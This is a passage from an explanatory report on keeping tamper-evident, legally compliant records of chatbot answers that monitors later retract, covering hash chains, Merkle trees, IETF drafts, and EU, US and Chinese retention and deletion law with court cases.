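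Putting each item in its own field makes the log much easier to search. In the team's tests on artificial data, a structured search for monitor decisions returned only relevant entries, while about one in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant.

### Chaining the entries together

A log should be append-only, meaning that programs can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. A correction is then added as a new entry, and the mistake stays in the log. But an administrator with enough access may be able to lift the restriction, so the log also needs a way to reveal tampering.

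The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and the same text always gives the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the event and on the previous fingerprint:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the event, `h_(i-1)` is the previous fingerprint, `||` means joining the two together, and `H` is the hash function.

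A toy hash function illustrates the chain. Each event becomes a five-digit number, with the time first and the dose last, so 21510 means "10 milliliters at 2:15". A flag has 00 in place of a dose. The function joins the event's number with the previous hash, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the first event, the previous hash is 0.

| Event | Number | Joined to the previous fingerprint | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if the first event is changed to 5 ml |
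|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer shown, 10 ml | 21510 | 021510 | 573 | 568 |
| Flag | 21500 | 57321500 | 979 | 476 |
| Replacement, 5 ml | 21605 | 97921605 | 253 | 897 |

Suppose an employee later changes the first event to 5 milliliters to make it look as if the chatbot had been right. An auditor who recalculates the first fingerprint gets 568, but the log has 573. If the employee changes that fingerprint to 568, the second entry no longer matches, and correcting the second breaks the third. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every fingerprint to the end of the log, and the last one changes from 253 to 897.

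The toy function is far too weak for real use. An answer of 7 milliliters at 2:25 would also have the fingerprint 573, so someone could swap it in without breaking the chain. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible fingerprints. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

### Why someone else must hold a fingerprint

A hash chain protects against an employee who can alter a few entries, but not against an operator that holds the only copy. The operator can rewrite the first event, recalculate everything after it and present a chain with no breaks. Agent Flight Recorder adds about 48 microseconds of work per event, and at that speed an operator could rebuild a log of 100,000 events in about five seconds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that if the operator runs the append-only storage,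 people still have to trust the operator.

The remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to an outside witness. If the witness has 253 on file, the operator can't later present a chain that ends in 897. The witness doesn't need to see any conversations.

Linked fingerprints are much older than chatbots. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on proving when a document existed. Certificate Transparency applied a related structure across the internet, in public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

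A Merkle tree combines many fingerprints into one. With eight events, the program fingerprints each event, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair, which leaves four. It repeats the pairing to get two, then one, called the root. Changing any event changes the root.

A Merkle tree also lets an operator prove that one event is in the log without revealing the others. To check the third of the eight events, the parent's lawyer needs that event, the root, and the fingerprints of the fourth event, the first pair, and the last four events combined. The lawyer combines the third event's fingerprint with those three, one at a time, and checks whether the result matches the root. The proof grows slowly as the log grows. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach found that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

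Agent Flight Recorder uses both structures. It chains the events, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, and combines each batch's root with the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It then posts the result to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. With 100 events per batch, posting cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. In the team's tests, the system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, with no false alarms. This mainly confirms that the program works as designed, since the mathematics already guarantees detection.

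Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is worth using mainly when the two sides haven't agreed on a neutral witness beforehand. If they have, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. A chatbot operator could name one in its terms of service.

The witness has to receive the fingerprint before the operator has a reason to change the record. In the medicine example, the flag comes 30 seconds after the dose appears. If the operator sends its witness a fingerprint only once an hour, it could rewrite the first event after seeing the flag, and the witness would receive only the fingerprint of the false version.

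### The user as a witness

The user's own device can receive a fingerprint with the answer, well before most late flags. VCT, the system that Xing and colleagues designed for chatbots, uses the device in roughly this way:

1. Each question and its answer form one entry, chained to the previous one. The entry also includes the time and the model's settings.
2. If the user asks for a new answer to an old question, the new one starts a separate branch and the old one stays in the record.
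3. The system combines the branches into one root per conversation, and the conversations into one root for the whole account.
4. The user's device and the server both sign the account's root. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make, but that anyone can check.

If the operator later produced a different history, the user could show a root that the operator had signed. The user's phone and laptop also exchange signed roots, which would expose an operator that showed a different history on each device. In the team's Python prototype, the security data added about 190 bytes to 21 kilobytes of conversation, or 0.9%.

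VCT would need some changes to cover retractions. Its rules cover things users do, such as regenerating an answer or deleting a conversation, but not corrections by the operator. The operator could record a correction as another branch, labeled with who made it. An entry is complete only when the model finishes its answer, so an answer that a monitor stops and erases partway might never enter the record. If the operator writes the app that makes the user's signature, the user has to trust that app or use an independent one.

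### Removing text but keeping its place

A complete log would include weapon instructions, strangers' addresses and parents' questions about their children's health. The operator may need to delete some of this text, but deleting a whole entry would break the chain that links the entries.

The solution is to keep the text out of the chain from the start. Agent Flight Recorder puts short records in the chain, each with a fingerprint of the event's content, and stores the encrypted content separately. If the operator erases the content, the record remains and the chain still passes every check. An auditor can see that something was there and when, much as Wikipedia's readers can see a crossed-out entry in a page's history.

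*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses this method in a gateway that decides which actions an AI agent may take. When someone has a right to have their data erased, the gateway clears the encrypted content but keeps the row in the log. Similarly, when a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces the conversation's root with a new fingerprint computed from a deletion label, the old root and the time.

An operator can also destroy the encryption key and leave the scrambled text where it is. This is useful when backups hold many copies of the text, because they all become unreadable at once. It works only if each text has its own independent key. Agent Flight Recorder calculates every key from one master secret, which saves storage. But anyone with that secret can recreate a destroyed key, so an operator using that design would have to erase the scrambled text as well.

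Separate keys also limit what an auditor can read. Someone investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to only those three. An operator could use the same keys to control which of its staff can read a removed answer.

### Fingerprints of guessable text

Someone can work out a short or easily guessed text from its fingerprint. If the log keeps only the fingerprint of the deleted dose, anyone with access to the log can fingerprint "1 milliliter", "2 milliliters" and so on, and find the match within 10 attempts. A longer answer is no safer if the person knows everything in it except the number. A computer that tries a billion ten-digit phone numbers per second can test all 10 billion in 10 seconds.

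The operator can prevent this by joining a long random number to the text before fingerprinting it. The operator stores the number with the text and deletes both together. After that, nobody without the number can use the remaining fingerprint to check a guess at the text. If the user's device received the number along with the answer, the user could still prove what the deleted answer was by fingerprinting the two together.

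### Draft standards for conversation records

If every company used its own log format, an auditor would need different tools for each. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common format for conversations called vCon. *The JSON format for vCon* (Petrie, 2026) describes it as a container for the participants, the conversation itself, any analysis of it and attached files. A participant can be a person, a bot or an organization.

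A company can sign a vCon, and any later change makes the signature invalid. To change a signed conversation, the company creates a new version that refers to the old one. There are two kinds:

- A redacted version has something removed. It should name the earlier version and the type of information removed. When a whole message is gone, an empty placeholder keeps its position, so the other messages keep their numbers.
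- An amended version has something added or changed. It copies everything else from the earlier version.

An operator would create a redacted version to remove weapon instructions, or an amended version to add a correction to a wrong dose. A single version can't be both, so an operator that removed an answer and added a notice would need to create two versions, one after the other.

In vCon, the link between versions is weaker than a hash chain. The new version should give the old one's identification number, but it needs a fingerprint of the old version only if it also gives a web address for it. With the number alone, an operator could replace the old version, sign the replacement and leave the reference unchanged. Operators that use vCon for retractions should therefore always include the fingerprint.

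vCon is still a draft, though an IETF working group has adopted it. At a July meeting, the group discussed an extension for recording what AI agents do but did not adopt it, according to the minutes published by the IETF (2026). One participant suggested widening the group's official scope to cover agents once it finishes its current work.

That discussion drew on two proposals. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed record of an agent's messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events, and recommends write-once storage for archives. A company could record a monitor's flag or a replacement answer as a system event. *vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) places such a record inside a vCon, next to the conversation that people saw. It suggests a separate entry for each tool call, so that a company can redact one without changing the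 rest.

Other drafts build on SCITT, an IETF design in which companies register signed statements in a log that others can check. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published in June, sets out the design. By late November, the IETF's page for this work, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, listed 39 related documents, 15 of them with "agent" in their titles. The most relevant to retraction is *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), which covers records of an AI system's refusals.

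Two further drafts deal with agents more generally. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with a built-in hash chain. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) covers who asked an agent to act and with what authority.

| Document | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| SCITT architecture | Published as a proposed standard in June 2026 |
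| Petrie's vCon format | Working group draft, fourth revision, expires March 11, 2027 |
| Kamimura's refusal records | Individual draft, fourth revision, expires April 27, 2027 |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture | Draft, first revision, expires March 11, 2027 |
| Sharif's audit trail | Draft, first revision, expires February 19, 2027 |
| Birkholz and colleagues' agent records | Individual draft, expired August 29, 2026, apparently with no newer version |
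| McCarthy-Howe's agent session | Individual draft, expired November 21, 2026, apparently with no newer version |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. An expired draft may return, but no finished IETF standard yet covers the full history of an edited chatbot answer. An operator starting today could use vCon's versions for the conversation and add its own fields for the monitor's verdict and the notice.

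### Partial records in use

Some services keep parts of this record. When one Claude model declines a request and another takes over, Anthropic lists every attempt in a field called `usage.iterations`. In Anthropic's example, Claude Fable 5 reads 535 tokens and writes none, and then Claude Opus 4.8 reads 412 and writes 264. The list is for billing, so it records token counts but not the text.

Inspect, a tool for testing AI models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps a fuller record of these handoffs. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model the tester requested and which one answered, and it marks the point in the message where one took over from the other. It also counts the handoffs in each test. Without this record, a tester could credit one model with another's answer.

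The guide says that when a second model answers, Anthropic doesn't report why the first one declined. According to Anthropic's documentation, the handoff marker now includes the policy area, so the guide is probably out of date on this point. If the log omits the reason, nobody can later tell whether the monitor was right.

ISMS Copilot, an assistant for information security work, stops users from deleting a conversation if its monitor has flagged a message in it. The monitor checks messages after they have been sent, as ISMS Copilot's *Why flagged conversations cannot be deleted* explains. When it flags one, the service records the event privately and emails its security team. The service may also keep the conversation longer than the user's settings normally allow, even if the user has turned on its advanced data protection mode.

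Blocking the user from deleting a flagged conversation preserves the context a reviewer needs, but it also keeps every private message in it because of one flag, which may be a false alarm. The help page describes no similar restriction on the company's staff, although the company would have more reason than the user to alter the record in a dispute over a retracted answer.

### False and missing entries

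A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since a certain time, but not that the entry was true when the operator wrote it. If the operator's program records "5 milliliters" while the screen shows 10, the chain will protect the false entry just as it would a true one. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit for entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine. They also don't promise that every event reaches the log.

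An earlier version of Kamimura's draft *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (2026) says it offers no "cryptographic proof that no unlogged generation occurred". A log can therefore contain a valid entry for the refusal that replaced a retracted answer, but no record of the answer itself.

Auditors can look for such gaps by holding their own test conversations. They would save each answer as it streams, wait for the operator to change some, and then ask for the matching log entries. If the log omitted one edit in 20, a sample of 59 edited answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one omission. The auditors would need to use ordinary accounts, because an operator that recognized them could keep careful logs only for their conversations.

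## Which laws require the record to be kept, and which require deletion

How long an operator must keep an original answer depends mostly on what the chatbot is for and who runs it. The EU AI Act has the broadest logging rules, but they cover only systems the Act classifies as high-risk and don't apply yet.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The law firm Cooley lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure as high-risk uses. The Act also covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices.

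Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on the purpose that the provider, the company selling it under its own name, gives in its instructions and marketing. An all-purpose chatbot therefore doesn't become high-risk because a parent asks it about fever medicine. A chatbot that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients see a doctor first would normally be high-risk. A chatbot sold to calculate doses for individual patients would probably count as a medical device, and most such devices would be high-risk too.

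Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its use. If a monitor flags a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer, that event clearly belongs in the log. But Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For other systems, it doesn't expressly require the log to contain the original answer, and it doesn't forbid later changes to the entries.

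*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and model versions aren't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation, oversight and repair. In the medicine example, such a log could contain both doses without showing which one the parent read.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organization using the system to each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A hospital that built a high-risk chatbot on OpenAI's models therefore couldn't rely on OpenAI's default of saving responses for 30 days.

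Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health, to the national authorities. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Medical devices mostly follow separate EU rules for reporting injuries. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Correcting the dose on one user's screen probably wouldn't break this rule if the log kept the original, but replacing the model that wrote it without saving the old version might.

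The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. According to Cooley, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in the first list and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

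### Three US rules on altered records

Some older US rules deal with altered records much more directly.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic records in drug research and manufacturing. Under 21 CFR 11.10(e), a secure audit trail must record the time of every entry, change and deletion, and changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information." If a drug company's chatbot asks trial participants about side effects and records "mild headache" when a participant reported a severe one, the company can correct the entry, but the original must stay readable. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would generally not enforce the audit-trail requirement itself, but companies must still follow the other rules that require the records.

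Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep their business communications, usually for three years. For decades, brokers that kept them electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023, they have been able to use an audit trail instead. It must record every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and let the broker recreate the original.

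A broker's chatbot might tell a customer that selling a fund carries no fee, then replace the answer a few seconds later. The first answer would still count as a communication, because it reached the customer. A broker that kept only the replacement would probably violate the rule.

The third rule, 45 CFR 164.526, lets patients ask a hospital, doctor or health insurer to amend their health records. If the hospital agrees, it must at least identify the affected record and attach the correction or a link to it. This resembles appending a correction to a chatbot's answer. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to inform people who have the old information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient. If the hospital refuses, the patient can add a statement of disagreement.

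| Rule | When a chatbot transcript is covered | What happens to the original after a change |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Another FDA rule requires the company to keep the information, or the company submits it to the FDA | It stays readable, and the audit trail records the change |
| SEC, Rule 17a-4 | A broker exchanges it with a customer as part of its business | With the audit-trail option, the broker must be able to recreate it |
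| Health privacy, 45 CFR 164.526 | A hospital, doctor or insurer keeps it in a patient's medical or billing record, or uses it to make decisions about the patient | The correction is attached or linked |

None of these rules would cover the parent's conversation with an ordinary consumer chatbot. If the parent had instead used a chatbot on the website of the child's hospital, and the hospital had saved the conversation in the child's file, the wrong dose would be part of a medical record and the third rule would apply.

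### Erasure under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company needs a reason to keep personal data. It may collect only the data its purpose requires (data minimisation) and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. A question about a child's fever is personal data if the operator can link it to the family, and health data gets extra protection.

The chatbot's answer probably counts as personal data too. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam script. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. A chatbot's advice about a particular child is similar to an examiner's comments about a candidate.

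The ruling also helps answer whether a wrong dose is "inaccurate" data that the operator must correct. The court said that Nowak couldn't use the right to correct personal data to fix his wrong exam answers, because the answers were meant to show what he knew at the time, and the mistakes were part of that. By the same reasoning, a log entry of "10 milliliters" accurately records what the chatbot wrote, even though the dose is wrong. An operator can therefore correct the dose on the screen and keep the old one in a log meant to document the conversation.

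Users can ask for their data to be erased under Article 17 of the GDPR, and companies normally have a month to respond. Companies may refuse if EU or national law requires them to keep the data, or if they need it for legal claims. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, so each law makes an exception for the other. The most workable reading is that an operator must keep the log for six months but should leave out personal details that aren't needed to investigate the system.

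Article 18 is less well known and fits retracted answers better. If a company no longer needs some data but the user needs it for a legal claim, the user can require the company to keep it. The company may then store the data, but may otherwise use it only with the user's consent or for limited purposes such as legal claims. A parent who suspected that an answer had changed could use this right to stop the company from deleting the original.

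The EU is considering changes to the GDPR in a separate bill. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that governments had delayed a vote on it because they disagreed about its content.

### What China's Article 14 requires

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 14 covers two situations:

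- If a provider discovers illegal content, it must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, fix the problem by measures such as further training, and report to the authorities.
- If a provider discovers that a user is using the service for illegal activities, it must take lawful measures such as warning the user or restricting, suspending or ending the service. It must also keep the relevant records and report to the authorities.

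Only the second duty mentions keeping records. If a chatbot writes a banned answer to an innocent question, Article 14 requires the provider to remove the answer and report it, but doesn't expressly require it to save the text. It also doesn't specify whether the provider must remove the text from its own log as well as from the user's view. In practice, the provider would probably keep a copy, because without one it would have trouble writing its report or training the model not to repeat the answer.

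China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, although these record technical events and needn't contain conversations. Article 11 of the interim measures forbids providers from unlawfully keeping users' questions and usage records in a form that identifies the users. It also requires providers to handle users' requests to delete personal information.

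Illegal content is a broad category in China that includes text inciting people to overthrow the state or undermine national unity. This could explain why DeepSeek removed answers about Tiananmen Square and Tibet, but Article 14 alone doesn't establish why it removed any particular answer. An honest mistake about a medicine dose doesn't obviously count as illegal content.

### When a lawsuit stops deletion

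In US federal courts, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. It must suspend routine deletion and put in place a "litigation hold", an instruction to keep the relevant records, as the New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement point out in a court filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. They apply when a company loses evidence it should have kept because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors they may assume the missing evidence was unfavorable to the company, require a finding that the company intended to keep the other side from using it.

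If the parent writes to the operator that the child is in the hospital after receiving 10 milliliters, the operator should expect a claim and preserve the original answer, the flag and the edit. Before that message, a single flag probably wouldn't have required the operator to preserve anything, because most flags never lead to a dispute. An operator whose software overwrites the original within seconds could therefore destroy the main evidence before it has a duty to preserve it.

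### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's past answers because these could show how often it had reproduced their articles. In January 2025, they asked the court to make OpenAI keep all of its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the conversations that users had asked it to delete.

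Four months later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Ona Wang (2025) noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would take such steps without an order. On May 13, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order. He left it in place in June, reasoning that some users might delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

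The order conflicted with OpenAI's promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it stored the affected data in a separate, secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The order didn't affect the versions of ChatGPT for large businesses and universities, or developers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing anything.

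The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so a US court order to keep European users' data doesn't qualify. OpenAI could perhaps have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it would have been hard to argue that millions of unrelated conversations were all necessary for one lawsuit.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of September 26, 2025, and the court approved this on October 9. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep most of the data it had already set aside, but not data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them apparently small news sites. The agreement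 did not change the ordinary duty to preserve evidence.

### What happened to the logs afterward

The dispute moved from keeping the logs to handing them over. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million conversations, then proposed to search it and provide only those that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to National Law Review, conversations without copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defense. An operator therefore can't assume that a keyword search will identify everything a court might order it to produce.

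OpenAI had used an AI tool to black out private details, making 19 billion redactions in the sample, about a thousand per conversation. According to News Plaintiffs, Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January.

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, with users' identities removed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate OpenAI's filter for blocking copied books and articles. The date matters because a log of final versions would not contain a copied article that a filter had removed.

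In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to penalize OpenAI. They allege it deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also say it had to replace over a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample because it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. They want the judge to tell the jury about the deletions and to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

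These are one side's claims, and an OpenAI spokesperson called them "blatantly false", according to the Associated Press report *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a timeline that runs to October 30, 2026, lists court orders from August that dismissed some of the publishers' claims. It lists no decision on the penalties, and the court appears not to have made one by early December.

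The case suggests that operators should build a way to preserve selected conversations before anyone sues them. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it couldn't preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. The publishers dispute that claim. The eventual order covered nearly every consumer's deleted chats.

### How Jake Moffatt proved what a chatbot said

Most disputes over a chatbot's answer will be small. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

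In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. An operator that leaves a wrong answer in place and posts the correction elsewhere could face the same objection.

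Moffatt used a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had said. Moffatt had emailed it to Air Canada in February 2023, and an employee replied three days later that the chatbot had used "misleading words." The airline therefore never seriously disputed the wording, and Rivers didn't need the airline's logs. The tribunal can also accept evidence that a court might exclude.

If Air Canada had silently changed the answer before Moffatt took the screenshot, the tribunal would have had to weigh Moffatt's memory against a transcript showing the correct policy. Moffatt would have needed to show only that the original answer was more likely than not wrong, but the airline would have controlled the best evidence.

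Rivers did count missing evidence against Air Canada on a different point. Moffatt said an employee had quoted a reduced fare of about 380 dollars. The airline denied this in general terms but didn't provide the real fare, although it was in the best position to know. Rivers assumed the airline would have produced a different figure if it had one. A tribunal could treat a missing chat log the same way, particularly if the operator's own software had overwritten the original. But small claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts.

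### Chat logs in lawsuits over deaths

Complete conversation records matter most when a dispute is about months of messages. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They claimed that ChatGPT had harmful conversations with him for months and kept him from reaching out to family and friends (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI relies on the same conversations in its defense. It told the court that a "full reading" of the chat history shows that ChatGPT didn't cause the teen's death, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

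The argument shows why a log of only final versions could mislead a court, though nothing suggests that OpenAI retracted answers in this case. Suppose a monitor had replaced 30 harmful answers with a crisis line's phone number, each time after the user had read the original. The log would show 30 good responses and leave out the harmful answers, so the court couldn't see that each correction may have come too late.

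Sometimes the person harmed never used the chatbot. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT had intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). Adams couldn't have taken screenshots of her son's conversations, so her estate depends on what he or OpenAI saved. Giving users a copy of every changed answer wouldn't fully solve this problem.

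Several families' cases against OpenAI were before a San Francisco court in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### What Microsoft's copyright protection excludes

A late flag can also change who pays for a lawsuit. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over text that its AI services produce. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets the conditions for keeping this protection on its Azure OpenAI service. A customer whose application writes text must turn on the filter for protected text, instruct the model not to infringe copyrights, and test the application for copied material. The customer must also keep the test results and give them to Microsoft if someone makes a claim.

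Since May 2024, the terms have excluded text that the asynchronous filter "retroactively" flags as protected material. If the filter flagged song lyrics late, as in Microsoft's "Hey Jude" example, a customer sued by the song's owner would have to pay for its own defense.

Removing the lyrics at once wouldn't restore the protection, because the exclusion depends on the flag, regardless of how long the text stayed on the screen. Removal might still help the customer in court by limiting the harm. For computer code, Microsoft makes an exception if the customer follows the license that the filter cites.

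These terms give customers a financial reason to use the default buffered filter. They also give customers who use the asynchronous filter a reason to lose the record of a flag. Losing it would be risky, because the customer has to show that it met Microsoft's conditions, and Microsoft's server sent the flag.

### Hiding an answer without destroying it

Most of these duties are compatible if the operator treats hiding an answer and deleting it as separate decisions. A 2021 EU regulation on terrorist content already works this way. When a hosting service takes down such content under the regulation, it must preserve a copy for six months, so that people can challenge the removal and the police can investigate. It may use the copy only for those purposes. The regulation covers material that users spread to the public, so it wouldn't normally apply to a private chat, but a chatbot operator could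 follow the same procedure:

1. Remove the answer from the user's screen and from the history the model reads, and leave a suitable notice in each.
2. Encrypt the original with its own key and store it apart from the main log.
3. Let a few trained people open the original, and record who opened it and why. They shouldn't report to the team that made the mistake.
4. Set a deletion date at the time of the move.
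5. If somebody complains or threatens to sue, suspend the deletion date for the conversations involved.
6. On the deletion date, erase the text and its key, but keep the log entry.

OpenAI's arrangement under the court order resembled the second and third steps, but the order initially had no end date and covered far more conversations than were needed for the lawsuit. A hold on individual conversations would let the operator keep its promises to everyone else.

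The table lists suggested periods for keeping the original answer from a general chatbot that no sector rule covers. These periods are judgments, not legal minimums.

| What the operator removed | How long to keep the original | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong medicine dose | Six months, or until any dispute ends | The user, and staff who handle complaints |
| Instructions for making a weapon | 90 days, to allow for an appeal or a report to the police | Trained safety staff |
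| A false claim about a neighbor | Until the neighbor's request is settled, unless a legal claim requires longer | Privacy and legal staff |
| A spelling mistake | As long as the rest of the conversation | The user |

Keeping the record for six months may not be long enough if a child is injured. In many US states, an adult has two or three years to sue over an injury, and that period often doesn't start for a child until they turn 18. Keeping every family's medical questions for two decades would be hard to justify under the GDPR. The operator could instead send the parent a digitally signed copy of the original answer with the correction, so the family could keep the evidence for as long as they wanted after the operator deleted its copy.

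The operator can't do this with weapon instructions or a stranger's private data, but it could give the user a signed receipt with the time, the category and a fingerprint of the removed text. If the user later sued, the court could ask for the original while it still existed and check it against the receipt. The receipt should also give the date the original will be deleted, so the user knows how long they have to ask the operator to preserve it.
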